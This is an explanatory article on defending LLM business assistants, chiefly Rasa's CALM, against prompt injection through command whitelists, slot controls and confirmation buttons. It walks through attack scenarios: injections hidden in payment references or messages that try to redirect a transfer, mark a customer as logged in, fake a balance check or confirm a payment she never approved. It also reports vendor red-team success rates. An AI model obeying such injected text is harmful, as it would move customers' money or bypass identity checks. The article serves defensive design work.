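# Command whitelists as a defence against prompt injection in business assistants

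## Why business assistants are exposed to prompt injection

A business assistant is a chat or voice system that carries out a company's defined tasks for customers or staff, such as transfers, returns or bookings. Many now use a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, to work out what a customer wants. The model can handle phrasing that older software could not, but text can also make it follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's, a weakness that security engineers have called prompt injection since 2022. One defence is the command whitelist, which lets the model request only a few listed operations, such as starting a task or storing a value, and leaves everything else to ordinary code.

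Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reported in August that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used rankings of software risks, still ranks prompt injection first among risks to language-model applications. Incidents have been limited, so the ranking reflects how serious the weakness could be more than a long record of damage.

### A bank transfer, step by step

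Suppose a customer types that she wants to send $55 to John. The bank needs a recipient and an amount before it moves any money. It probably also wants to check her balance, and perhaps to ask for confirmation above a certain sum. A company's business logic is the set of steps, conditions and checks it requires before it carries out a task.

*Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes CALM, an assistant-building system from Rasa, the software company where all the authors worked. In its minimal example, a developer writes only three steps for a money transfer: collect the recipient, collect the amount and initiate the transfer. Such a sequence is called a flow. The recipient and the amount are slots, which are named fields with a fixed type, here text for the recipient and a decimal number for the amount. The developer also writes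 the question the assistant asks when a slot is empty. Longer flows add branches, calls to other flows and requests to the bank's own systems, for instance to fetch the balance.

During a conversation, the assistant keeps a record, called the dialogue state, of which tasks are under way, how far each has got and what values it has collected. If a customer interrupts a transfer to John to ask for her balance, the state still holds "John" in the recipient slot, so the assistant can resume the transfer afterwards. The state is also an attacker's most attractive target, because someone who can change the recipient slot just before the last step can redirect the payment without touching the bank's payment software.

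### Why a model cannot keep instructions and data apart

A developer using a language model assembles a prompt from their own instructions, the conversation so far and often outside material, such as a document or a customer record. The model receives all of this as one continuous run of text.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the centre. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers learned to prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's values separately, so the database can never interpret a value as a command. Language models have no such separation. They predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far,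 whoever wrote them. Developers can train a model to give priority to their instructions, or mark outside text as data. Both measures help, but the model still has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection.

He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with lower privileges tricks into using its higher privileges on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but in his view they have to assume that a language model can always be confused and limit the damage that results.

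An injection can reach the model by two routes. In direct prompt injection, the user types it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to manipulate it into a large discount. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the assistant and puts the text in something that the model will later read. David C's example is a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's model to approve the application. At a bank, the injection might be in the reference line of an incoming payment or in an invoice that the customer uploads.

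Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention this distinction only in a footnote because they want designs that withstand both kinds of attack. It is still useful for a business assistant, since a company can decide how much outside text the model receives but not what customers type.

### How vulnerable current models are

Model developers have made injection much harder. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models are an example, though the company has since released newer ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, which OpenAI generated with an automated attacker. Indirect attacks succeeded more often, at an average rate of 3.77% against Sol and about 3% against its two sister models. These figures come from separate tests, so the size of the gap means little, but its direction fits the account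 above. A model has more difficulty treating text from a tool or a document with suspicion when its task is to read that text.

Anthropic published more detailed results in September 2026, in the system card (the technical and safety report) for its model Claude Fable 5.1. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,804 indirect attacks, selected from public hacking competitions, across 37 scenarios. An attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 1.0% against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against the most robust model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most of the rest.

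A second test went worse. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each. It succeeded at least once in 38 of them, and 57% of all its attempts succeeded. However, one of Anthropic's safety classifiers had diverted about 64% of the requests from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack went through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a break. This is good news about Fable 5.1, but it is less reassuring for someone who deploys the product, since an attacker can benefit whichever model answers. Against Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic tested alongside, the same attacker succeeded in all 40 scenarios, and some of the attacks worked on Opus 5 itself. Anthropic describes the set-up as highly permissive, because a real attacker could rarely practise on the exact target. The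 scenarios also involved programming, so the percentages do not carry over to a bank's assistant.

Some evidence suggests that assistants can resist prompt injection. In June, the programmer Simon Willison wrote about a public challenge to extract a secret from an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, with a few lines of anti-injection rules in its prompt. He reported that all 6,000 attempts had failed, and took this as a sign that the laboratories' training works. Even so, Willison (2026) advised against any production system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failures do not rule out that a more sophisticated attempt could succeed. PromptArmor, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the matter, reports that such attempts do succeed. Its *FrontierBreach* benchmark consists of attacks on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and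 the company says that they work against leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

A company also cannot solve the problem by choosing a bigger model. In *Breaking agent backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues tested 31 models on a benchmark drawn from more than 194,000 crowdsourced attacks. Models with better reasoning were more secure, but size did not correlate with security.

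### Two attackers

What a defence has to do depends heavily on who is attacking. One attacker is a customer who wants something the company forbids, such as a refund outside the policy or a transfer above the daily limit. This attack harms the company. The customer normally types the injection directly and can keep rephrasing it until the company intervenes. The other attacker is a third party who wants to harm the customer, for example by having her assistant send money to the wrong account. He usually has to plant his text in data that the model will read. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a third party's injection can also arrive through the chat, when the customer unwittingly copies malicious text from a website and pastes it in.

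OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the assistant to a human customer-service agent, who works for an employer but deals with customers who may threaten them or lie, for example by claiming that a refund never arrived. Sensible employers expect these tactics to work occasionally, so they use software to limit the refunds each customer can receive.

David C takes a rule of thumb from a public exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This rule shows why the two attackers, the customer and the third party, need different treatment. It is fairly easy to apply to the customer, who gains nothing by tricking the assistant if it can do for her only what she could do herself in the bank's app. It is much harder to apply to a stranger who writes a payment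 reference. He has no rights over her account, so a model that reads the reference should have none either, but the same model is serving her and needs her rights to do so. The same transfer to a new recipient is routine if she asked for it and theft if he did. A list of permitted operations can exclude what the bank never allows, but it can't distinguish her request for a permitted operation from his.

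### Filters, hardened instructions and built-in limits

Most defences try to keep the model from being fooled. A developer can add explicit prohibitions to the model's instructions, as in the email challenge, or use a filter to scan incoming text for attacks before it reaches the model. David C warns in particular against filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword them endlessly. Filters that use their own language model are more capable, but OpenAI reports that effective attacks now look like social engineering. One email from 2025, written as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, worked in half of the test runs against ChatGPT. To catch such a message, a filter has to detect a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

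In the Anthropic tests, switching on a detector that inspects incoming material for injections cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 57% of attempts to 13%. But the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded fell only from 38 to 36. A filter this good slows an attacker down and gives the defender more failed attempts to notice, but it doesn't keep a persistent attacker out. Vendors have started to acknowledge this. In *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026), Mick McNeil, whose company Deliverance AI sells banks control software for AI agents, says the company designs its product on the assumption that an injection will get through.

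Limits built into the system still apply after an attack has manipulated the model. If the payment code blocks refunds above $100, it blocks them whatever the model outputs and however the attack is worded. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue for the general principle that once a model has taken in untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They consider this achievable even with a vulnerable model, but the assistant can then no longer take on arbitrary tasks. For a bank, that restriction is probably modest, since it knows in advance which tasks it wants to offer. The system can also require a person to confirm each sensitive action, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that tired or overloaded people approve things they should not.

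### Three architectures

How much an attacker can do with an injection depends on what the model's output can change, and this is the biggest difference between three generations of assistants.

Before large language models, most commercial assistants, including Google's Dialogflow, Microsoft's LUIS, IBM's Watson and Rasa's earlier product, used an intent classifier. The classifier assigns each message to one of a fixed set of labels, such as "book taxi", and a companion step extracts values such as the destination. An attacker can therefore cause only a wrong label or a wrong value. But customers' messages often don't correspond to a single label. Bocklisch and colleagues give the example of "I lost my wallet", which might call for blocking a card or replacing it. Standard classifiers also ignore context, so developers have to write extra code to work out what a plain "yes" refers to. Once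 an assistant has several hundred intents, people also struggle to remember how they differ.

A prompt-driven agent is at the other extreme. Guided by written instructions, the model decides the next step, calls the company's tools and writes the replies. The agent handles requests that nobody planned for, but the business logic exists only as text in the prompt, next to whatever the attacker has written. David C argues that a developer should assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the same tools.

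Whitelist designs use a language model only for understanding. In CALM, the model reads the whole conversation, so when the assistant asks whether a traveller is flying economy and the answer is "sadly", it can interpret that as yes. It then returns a short series of commands from a fixed list. A deterministic program, the dialogue manager, validates the commands, updates the dialogue state and runs the flow that the developer wrote. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar design, the action-selector pattern, in which the model picks from predefined actions and never receives their results. Bocklisch and colleagues claim that a malicious user cannot override the business logic by prompt injection, because commands cannot remove or modify a flow that is already running. They argue this from the design, and their experiments cover development effort, complex dialogues and scaling to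 large numbers of tasks rather than prompt injection.

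## From a customer's message to a list of commands

CALM handles each customer message in four steps and uses the language model only in the first. The command generator sends the model a prompt and gets back a list of commands. The dialogue manager then validates the commands and updates the dialogue state. If the customer does something other than answer the last question, such as changing her mind, the manager also adds a ready-made routine for that situation. Finally, it runs the developer's flow until it needs more information from her.

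Bocklisch and colleagues described these steps in 2024. Rasa has since rewritten the prompts and changed the list of commands, but it still tells developers that the model suggests the next steps and does not execute them. Since October 2026, Rasa has also offered Mantle, a beta alternative in which developers build agents from skills and Python tools, so a company that uses Rasa's software is not necessarily using CALM.

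### What the model reads

The current default prompts appear in Rasa's *LLM Command Generators*, a page of its reference documentation. The wording varies with the model, but every version contains the same material:

- general instructions and the permitted commands, both written by Rasa
- the flows the customer could start, each with its name, description and slots
- the active flow, the slot the assistant has just asked about, and the values stored so far
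- the transcript of the conversation
- the customer's latest message, between triple quotation marks

By default the prompt also gives the date and time, so that the model can interpret a phrase like "next Friday".

The prompt shows that a money transfer flow exists and needs a recipient and an amount, but it doesn't include the flow's steps. The model therefore has no information about the bank checking the balance or blocking sums above a limit, unless the developer mentions this in a description. Descriptions also affect which command the model chooses, and Rasa advises developers to start with them when a flow starts at the wrong moment or the model extracts a value badly. In Rasa's example, the description of the amount slot contains an instruction to extract the number and ignore the currency.

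An attacker's text can enter this prompt in several places. One is the latest message, which Rasa limits to 420 characters by default, or roughly 70 words; a longer message triggers an error routine. The limit leaves less room for an elaborate injection, but the transcript also contains earlier messages, so a patient attacker could spread the text over several of them. The text can also enter through slot values. The prompts include an instruction to copy text values exactly as the customer gave them, and a stored value reappears on later turns inside the developer's own structured data.

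The transcript also includes the assistant's replies. If a reply lists recent payments, it may contain reference lines that strangers wrote, and the model will read them on the next turn. CALM's default prompts can therefore pass the results of actions to the model, which the action-selector pattern prevents.

Rasa's default model is the November 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the newest models it provides ready-made prompts for are GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. By default, a CALM assistant therefore runs on an older model than those for which OpenAI and Anthropic reported such low rates of successful injection in 2026. Developers can choose another model, but the case for the architecture shouldn't depend on the newest models' resistance to injection.

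### How CALM shortlists flows

A large company may have hundreds of flows, too many to describe in one prompt. CALM can therefore select a shortlist before it calls the model. When the developer trains the assistant, a separate embedding model converts the description of each flow into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. When a message arrives, the software converts it to a vector too and picks the 20 flows with the closest vectors.

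The current version shortlists flows by default. It always includes flows already under way, because an answer like "yes" or "$45" doesn't resemble any flow's description. Developers can mark other flows that it should always include. The software leaves out any flow whose start condition is false.

Bocklisch and colleagues report a "Hit@20" score of 100%, meaning that the shortlist of 20 always contained the correct flow. They don't describe the test behind this figure. The only assistant they describe has 14 flows, and a shortlist of 20 would include all 14 whatever the customer wrote. The score is informative only if they measured it on an assistant with more than 20 flows, so it is weak evidence that the shortlist would work for a company with hundreds of tasks.

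Shortlisting reduces the number of flows shown to the model at a time, but it is not a barrier to attack, because the attacker writes the message that determines the shortlist.

Someone who wants to trigger the flow for raising a card limit only has to mention card limits. Start conditions are a stronger defence because code evaluates them, but the stored values they depend on may have come from the model.

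### The permitted commands

The dialogue manager keeps active flows on a dialogue stack and always runs the topmost one first. Bocklisch and colleagues allow the model seven commands for changing the stack and the rest of the state, and it typically returns one to three commands per message. Rasa now maintains two main command lists, one for assistants that search company documents and one for the rest.

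| 2024 paper | 2026 documentation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| StartFlow | `start flow` | Puts a flow on the stack, or resumes one already there |
| SetSlot | `set slot` | Stores or replaces one value |
| CancelFlow | `cancel flow` | Triggers the cancellation routine for the current flow |
| Clarify | `disambiguate flows` | Makes the assistant ask which of several flows the customer means |
| KnowledgeAnswer | `provide info` or `search and reply` | Triggers an answer from the company's documents |
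| ChitChat | `offtopic reply` or `search and reply` | Triggers the routine for small talk or, in the document-search list, a search |
| HumanHandoff | None | Passed the conversation to a human agent |
| None | `repeat message` | Repeats the assistant's last message |
| None | `continue agent`, `restart agent` | Continues or restarts a sub-agent, where the developer has added one |

SetSlot is the only command in which the model can write free text. The others take either no argument or the names of flows and sub-agents that the developer has defined. No command contains a condition or a direct call to the bank's payment system. Even an attacker with complete control of the model's output can act only through flow names and slot values.

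The list is fixed during a conversation, but it changes between releases. Rasa removed HumanHandoff in release 3.16 and tells developers who still want it to write a custom command. Developers can therefore extend the whitelist, and each command they add is one more that an attacker can try to trigger through an injection. The effect of a command can change too. Until release 3.14, the dialogue manager ignored a StartFlow command for an interrupted flow that was already on the stack, but now it resumes the flow. A company that has tested one release can't assume that its results hold for the next.

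Rasa's *Deprecated Components* describes an older, more restrictive version of the command generator. It used one prompt to start, cancel or clarify flows and another to fill slots, and by default the second prompt could produce only SetSlot commands. Rasa split the work this way to make it easier for small, cheap models, and plans to remove this version in release 4.0. The split may also have improved security, since an injection that affected only the slot-filling call could not start a flow directly.

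Commands can also come from an intent classifier that a company runs alongside the language model. If their commands differ on which flow to start or what to put in a slot, the assistant uses the classifier's command. By default, Rasa skips the language model when the classifier has already started a flow or filled the slot that the assistant asked for.

### A transfer, a correction and a balance enquiry

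Suppose the customer writes "I want to transfer $55 to John". This message supplies everything the minimal three-step flow needs, so the payment would go through before she could make a correction. Bocklisch and colleagues also give a longer flow, which checks that she has enough money and then asks her to confirm. The table follows the longer flow, with shortened slot names. It uses their commands for the first two messages, and the states of the stack follow from the rules they describe.

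| What the customer does | Commands | Stack before | Stack after the commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks to send $55 to John | `StartFlow(transfer_money)`, `SetSlot(recipient, John)`, `SetSlot(amount, 55)` | Empty | `transfer_money` |
| Changes the amount to $45 and asks for her balance | `SetSlot(amount, 45)`, `StartFlow(check_balance)` | `transfer_money` | `check_balance` and a correction routine, both above `transfer_money` |
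| Confirms the transfer | `SetSlot(confirmation, true)` | `transfer_money` | `transfer_money`, which makes the payment and then leaves the stack |

The model has to resolve every reference before it writes a command. If the customer had written "send him $55", the model would have had to infer from the transcript that "him" meant John. The dialogue manager doesn't interpret language, so it can't detect when the model has picked the wrong person.

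For the correction, the model uses the same SetSlot command as before, since the list has no separate command for corrections. The dialogue manager adds the correction routine. According to Rasa's *Conditions*, the stack entry for this routine records the corrected values and can name a step the flow should return to. This matters at a bank, where a larger amount may need a new balance check. In a sample conversation from the 2024 paper, a customer raises a transfer from $100 to $110 at the last moment, and the assistant asks for confirmation again with the new sum. Developers can also make the assistant ask before it accepts any correction (Rasa's *Configurations*).

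Once the balance flow finishes, the transfer is on top of the stack again. Starting with release 3.14, the assistant asks the customer whether she wants to return to it. Rasa says this is partly because the command generator sometimes mistakes a request to drop one task and start another for a temporary interruption. Such mistakes can happen without an attacker, and the question lets the customer correct them.

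Her final "yes" also passes through the model. In a similar conversation in Rasa's *Dialogue Understanding Tests*, the expected response to "yes" is a command that sets the confirmation slot to true. This confirmation protects against misunderstandings, but a manipulated model might be able to set the slot without the customer's "yes", unless the developer allows only a button or code to set it.

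Developers can inspect the commands afterwards. Rasa's *Put Next-Gen AI Assistants in Production Today with CALM* (2023), the post that launched the system, presents this as a debugging aid. It should also help developers investigate an attack, because the commands show when the model output a new recipient, though not why.

### What happens when the model cancels a flow

CancelFlow lets the model ask for a cancellation but not delete a task itself. The command has no argument for specifying what the dialogue manager should remove. The dialogue manager responds by putting a cancellation routine on top of the stack. The routine's entry records the flow to cancel and the parts of the stack that belong to the cancellation.

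Rasa calls such routines patterns, and they have the same syntax as any other flow. Its sample cancellation pattern runs an action that ends the flow, then sends the customer a fixed message saying that the assistant has cancelled it. The action is ordinary code, and Rasa's *Default Actions* describes it as a controlled way to end a conversation flow. A developer can replace the pattern by writing another flow with the same name, such as one that asks for confirmation before cancelling a transfer but not before cancelling a restaurant search.

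Bocklisch and colleagues rely on this arrangement when they write that commands cannot "directly" remove or modify flows on the stack. The word "directly" is important because, with the two-step sample routine, an injection that produces a CancelFlow command still ends the customer's task without asking her first. This is mostly a nuisance if she is transferring money, but it would be more serious if she were blocking a stolen card.

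Other routines cover situations such as interruptions, small talk, skipped questions and silence on the telephone. The clarification routine shows that a fixed response to each word would not be enough, because the right command depends on the conversation. If a customer writes only "card", the model can return a Clarify command that lists the flows for freezing, unfreezing and cancelling a card, and the assistant asks which she wants. If she then writes "cancel", the correct command is StartFlow for the card-cancellation flow, but in the middle of a transfer the same word would probably mean CancelFlow. The model uses the transcript to choose between them, and the dialogue manager acts on the command it receives.

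### Malformed and unexpected output

In the 2024 paper, the model writes commands as function calls, such as `StartFlow(transfer_money)`. The current prompts specify plain phrases with one action per line, such as `start flow transfer_money`. The command generator has to separate the command in each line from its arguments. Rasa sets the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, to 1.0 by default, so the same message may produce different commands.

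Some of the prompts for Claude models forbid inventing actions and give a made-up "respond" command as an example, presumably because models had tried something like it. If a manipulated model ignores the format and writes a paragraph instead, the paragraph contains no valid command. Rasa has a routine for when command generation fails. The customer doesn't see the model's paragraph, because CALM by default sends only replies that people wrote in advance.

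Correctly formatted output can still be wrong. Suppose the model outputs a command to start a flow called `remove_all_limits`, which the developer never wrote. Rasa says commands can use only existing flows and knowledge bases, so there is nothing to run. However, its command reference doesn't specify whether the dialogue manager skips that command and carries out the others, or rejects the whole list. This could matter if the list also contains a valid command that changes the recipient.

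The reference is also unclear about slots outside any active flow. Within a flow, the model has broad permission to set slots. If the assistant asks for the amount and the customer also gives a new recipient, the model can set both. For slots outside the flow, the default prompts restrict the model only through instructions. They describe `set slot` as setting a slot for the active flow, and a version for Claude 3.5 Sonnet limits the model, in its instructions, to the slots in that flow's list. An injection might override these instructions, so the protection depends on whether the dialogue manager enforces the same rule in code. Bocklisch and colleagues say that it validates commands, but not what it checks.

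The dialogue state might include a slot recording that the customer has passed an identity check. If the model could set this slot at any time, an attacker could get past the check using only a permitted command. The developer can explicitly bar the model from setting the slot rather than rely on undocumented behaviour.

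## How developer-written logic checks and executes a task

Once the dialogue manager is running a flow, the model takes no part in the steps. The damage an injection can do therefore depends on how the flow checks the values the model has stored and on which slots the developer lets the model fill.

### The longer transfer flow

Bocklisch and colleagues print a complete transfer flow in an appendix. With shortened slot names, it has six steps:

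1. Collect `recipient`, described as the name of a person.
2. Collect `amount`, without a currency.
3. Run `check_transfer_funds`, a piece of ordinary code that checks whether the customer has enough money.
4. If `has_sufficient_funds` is false, tell the customer, empty that slot and `amount`, and return to step 2.
5. Collect `final_confirmation`. If the answer is no, tell the customer that the transfer is off and stop.
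6. Run `execute_transfer`, then report success or failure.

The flow lists the information the bank needs but not how a customer might phrase it. The assistant skips a collect step if the slot already has a value, so when a customer writes "I want to transfer $55 to John", it goes straight to the funds check.

Suppose she has only $40 and adds an injection saying that balance checks are switched off today. The injection can influence the model, but the model doesn't perform the check. At most, the model can output a SetSlot command that sets `has_sufficient_funds` to true. Even that should fail, because the dialogue manager processes all the commands before it runs the flow, and step 3 then overwrites the flag. The flow continues to step 4 without waiting for a message, so the model can't change the flag back. This requires the code in step 3 to write the flag every time. If it left the flag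 unchanged when the balance lookup timed out, an earlier "true" from the model would remain.

The pause at step 5 gives an attacker more opportunity, because the customer's next message can change the recipient or the amount as well as answer the question. The paper's sample conversation with a raised amount doesn't show whether the assistant repeats the funds check or only the question. A safe flow would return to step 3 after any such change.

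A similar problem can arise when one flow calls another. According to Rasa's *Flow Steps*, the customer can still correct values from the called flow after it has finished, while the calling flow is active. If the called flow verified an account number and the customer then changes the number, the stored result still refers to the old one. The simplest remedy is for the payment code to repeat the important checks against the bank's records just before it moves the money.

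Rasa's *Thinking CALMly*, a guide for developers, recommends keeping logic in flows rather than custom code, so that anyone on the team can see how the assistant works. This also helps a security reviewer, who can read the branch in step 4 without knowing Python. But the branch is only as reliable as whatever wrote the slot it reads. For limits that matter, a bank probably wants both a visible branch and a check in the payment code.

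### Types and validation rules

The slot's type is the first check on a value. In Rasa's *Slots*, a boolean slot accepts only true or false, a categorical slot accepts only values from the developer's list, and a float slot accepts any decimal number. An attacker can't store a sentence in a float slot such as `amount`, but could store minus 55 or ten million.

A text slot accepts any string, and stored values reappear in later prompts, so an attacker could use `recipient` to keep an injection in the model's prompt for several turns. Rasa's *Enterprise-Grade Security*, a white paper that promotes CALM to companies, recommends sanitising stored values before they enter a prompt. Limiting their length and permitted characters would partly sanitise them.

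Developers can now attach such limits to the slot itself. The 2024 paper doesn't cover this real-time validation, which Rasa added later, in release 3.12 (*3.12 Launched*). The developer writes a condition, such as a pattern for telephone numbers or a range for amounts, and the assistant rejects any value that fails it and asks again. The condition applies in every flow that uses the slot and whenever the value arrives, even if the model sets an amount before the assistant has asked for one. However, each condition can refer only to its own slot, so it can enforce a maximum of $10,000 but can't compare the amount with the balance.

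That kind of comparison requires a branch in the flow or a custom validation action, which is code that can query other systems. Rasa runs validation actions only at the step that collects the slot. Because the assistant normally skips the question when the slot already has a value, developers should test these actions with values that the customer gives before being asked.

Rasa also mentions that developers can use a slot's description for validation. This is much weaker than a developer-written rule, because the model reads the description in the same prompt as the attacker's text. Rasa's prompt for GPT-5.2 also contains an instruction not to validate slot values, since the system will handle errors later. This division of labour is sensible, but if the developer writes no rules, the only check left is the slot's type.

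The recipient needs more than a format check. *Thinking CALMly* gives the example of an online shop customer who refers to a recent order as "the leather bag". The model could fill in the product name, order number and date. Rasa recommends that the model supply only the order number and that code fetch the rest, because the model might otherwise combine details from different orders.

At a bank, this design also improves security. The model can only pick one of the customer's saved payees, and code reads the name and account number from the same record, so the two always match. If the model filled in both, an injection could combine John's name with an attacker's account, and the confirmation question would still show "John". With saved payees, the attacker would first have to get their account onto the customer's list, so adding a payee should be a separate flow with stricter checks, such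 as a second login step. The demonstration assistant that Bocklisch and colleagues built treats adding a contact as a separate task, though the paper describes no such login step.

### Conditions on starting a flow

Some flows should be available only to certain customers, or only after an identity check. In Rasa's *Starting Flows*, a start condition lets the flow that shows a customer's latest bill start only when the slots `authenticated` and `email_verified` are both true.

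*Thinking CALMly* gives the example of a company that lets only premium customers talk to a live agent. The developer could write the restriction in the flow's description and let the model apply it, but a customer could then try to persuade the model that she is a premium member. If the developer instead uses a start condition that checks the slot recording her membership, persuading the model won't get her to an agent unless the model can also change that slot.

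In Rasa, a flow can still start another flow whose condition is false, by linking to it or calling it. This is useful for security because a developer can set a flow's condition to `False` so that customers can reach it only through another flow, such as one that checks their identity first.

The other exception is riskier. If a developer has also set up an intent classifier to trigger a flow, a specially formatted message that names the intent can start the flow even when its condition is false. The message arrives as customer input, so a company that uses such triggers for sensitive tasks should repeat the condition as a branch inside the flow.

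### Which slots the model may write

A start condition that checks `authenticated` gives no protection if the model can set `authenticated`. CALM handles this with slot mappings, which specify the components that may fill a slot.

According to Rasa's slot documentation, a slot without a declared mapping defaults to `from_llm`, which lets the command generator fill it at any point in the conversation, whether or not the assistant has asked for it. This default is convenient for `amount`, because customers often give the sum in their first message. But if a developer forgets to declare a mapping for a flag such as `is_logged_in`, the model can mark a customer as logged in.

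A customer who hasn't logged in could attack this flag by sending an injection that makes the model output a SetSlot command that sets `is_logged_in` to true. The value has the right type, and no validation rule can reject it, because true is the correct value for a customer who has logged in. If the dialogue manager stores it, she can then use an ordinary request to start any flow whose start condition depends on the flag.

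The prompt lists slots by flow, so it probably omits a flag that no flow collects, and she would have to guess the flag's name. That might stop her, but `is_logged_in` is an obvious guess, and Rasa's own example uses it.

The dialogue manager may also refuse to set a slot that no flow is requesting. Rasa's *Defining Responses* similarly recommends that buttons set only slots requested by the active flow or by one that the model is starting in the same turn. If the software also enforces this for the model's commands, the model can't set `is_logged_in` as long as no flow collects it. A company shouldn't rely on this for its login check.

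If `controlled` is a slot's only mapping, the slot can be filled only by custom code, a button or a step in a flow, and not by the model. Rasa gives `is_logged_in` as an example. Developers can combine `controlled` with other mappings, but Rasa warns that the model may then be able to fill the slot.

A controlled slot can still be out of date. When a flow ends, Rasa by default empties the slots the assistant collected from the customer but keeps those that custom code set, so `has_sufficient_funds` stays true after a successful transfer. The appendix flow is safe because it runs the funds check every time, but another flow that read the flag without repeating the check could approve a payment based on an old balance. For login flags, developers can make the assistant run an action on every turn to update the slot, so that it becomes false when the customer's session expires.

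Rasa gives a more reassuring account in its white paper, writing that "User input and retrieved data do not directly control slot values" and that an error in transcribing a phone call cannot overwrite a slot "unless the flow explicitly allows it". Both statements fit controlled slots. For other slots, the first is true only in that the model and the dialogue manager come between the customer's words and the stored value. If a customer types "$45", the amount becomes 45, as intended. The second statement is hard to reconcile with a default that lets the model fill a slot at any step, even if the developer has declared nothing.

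The documentation deserves more weight here because it specifies how the software behaves and developers build from it. The white paper says that controlled slots protect sensitive values, but a buyer could easily assume that its description of a carefully configured assistant applies to every CALM assistant.

Rasa chose the opposite default for Mantle, its newer system. In *memory.yml*, the model may not write a field unless the developer marks it as `llm_settable` or a collect step asks the customer for it. Developers can also make a field immutable, so nothing can change it after the first write.

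This is a better default because if a developer forgets something in Mantle, the assistant fails to store a value it needs, and someone notices in testing. The same oversight in CALM gives the model one permission too many while the assistant works normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it. A company using CALM should therefore check every slot and mark as controlled any that a customer's words should never fill.

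### Confirmation

The confirmation slot is harder to protect because its value has to come from the customer. The appendix flow sets `ask_before_filling` to true for this slot, so when the flow reaches the question, the assistant discards any value already there and asks. Without this setting, an injection in the first message could supply the recipient, the amount and the confirmation all at once, and the assistant would skip the question because the slot was already filled.

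The model interprets the customer's reply to a confirmation request, so that customers can write "go ahead then" instead of a fixed word. Suppose the assistant earlier listed a customer's recent payments, and one of them had an injection in its reference line. When the assistant asks her to confirm a transfer, she asks about the fee instead. If the injection makes the model output a command that sets `final_confirmation` to true, the flow makes the transfer even though she never agreed to it.

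Models also make such mistakes without an attacker. In *LLM set's slots without user input*, a thread on Rasa's forum, a developer reported that the model had filled a slot wrongly. Another user suggested `ask_before_filling`, but the developer replied that the slot had been empty beforehand. This is only one report, but it shows that the setting removes old values and can't detect a wrong new one.

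Rasa offers a stricter setting, `force_slot_filling`, which makes the assistant ignore every command except the one that fills the slot it has just asked about. Rasa designed it mainly for free-text feedback, where a customer's comments might accidentally start another task. In a transfer, it would prevent the customer's reply from changing the recipient when she is asked to confirm. It would also prevent her from correcting the amount then, so she would have to answer no and start again. The model could still record a yes she didn't give, because it can still set the confirmation slot.

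The developer can remove the model from this decision by making `final_confirmation` a controlled slot and having the assistant display "Yes" and "No" buttons. Each button has a payload, a message that the chat window sends when the customer clicks it. Rasa's software converts the payload directly into a command to set the slot, without any language understanding, so an injection that controls the model's entire output still can't confirm the payment.

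The question above the buttons can also help the customer notice a changed recipient. Rasa's reply templates can insert slot values, so "you want to transfer $110 to John?" can show the same stored values that the payment code will use. But the customer may not read the question carefully, a problem Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warned about for human approval in general.

Buttons also have weaknesses. In *Slots Set By Clicking Buttons*, an older forum thread about Rasa's software before CALM, a user explained that most chat interfaces don't distinguish internally between a clicked payload and typed text. If this is still true of a company's interface, customers can type the payload themselves. They may not have to guess the format, because a developer reported in *Button SetSlot displaying when clicked* that clicking a confirmation button displayed the raw command in the chat, and that the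 same thing happened in Rasa's demonstration assistant.

A customer who types "yes" in the payload format does little harm, because she has still confirmed. Typing a value for `is_logged_in` this way could be serious, since a controlled slot accepts values from buttons as well as code. The chat interface should therefore discard typed messages in the payload format, and the code behind each sensitive task should check the login with the bank's own session system.

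An old button can also confirm the wrong payment. Suppose the customer is asked whether to send $55 to John, but asks about something else before answering. An injection changes the recipient, and she then scrolls up and clicks the original "Yes". In the forum example, the button's payload contains only the value true, so it doesn't identify the order being confirmed. A developer could generate the buttons in code and include a one-time number tied to the recipient and amount, which the payment code would check against the current values. Rasa recommends tracking tokens to detect repeated messages, but only in general terms.

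On the telephone, the closest equivalent is the keypad. On supported voice channels, Rasa lets developers restrict a step to key presses, so that the software doesn't pass the caller's speech to the dialogue system during that step. A caller can't type an injection with a few digits. Developers should still check that code, not the model, turns the key press into a confirmation.

Mantle attaches the confirmation step to the tool that performs the action. In Rasa's *Tool Constraints*, the system holds a call to a sensitive tool, asks the customer to approve it and runs it only if she does. Developers can write the question themselves. If they don't, the model writes it, and a manipulated model could describe a payment wrongly.

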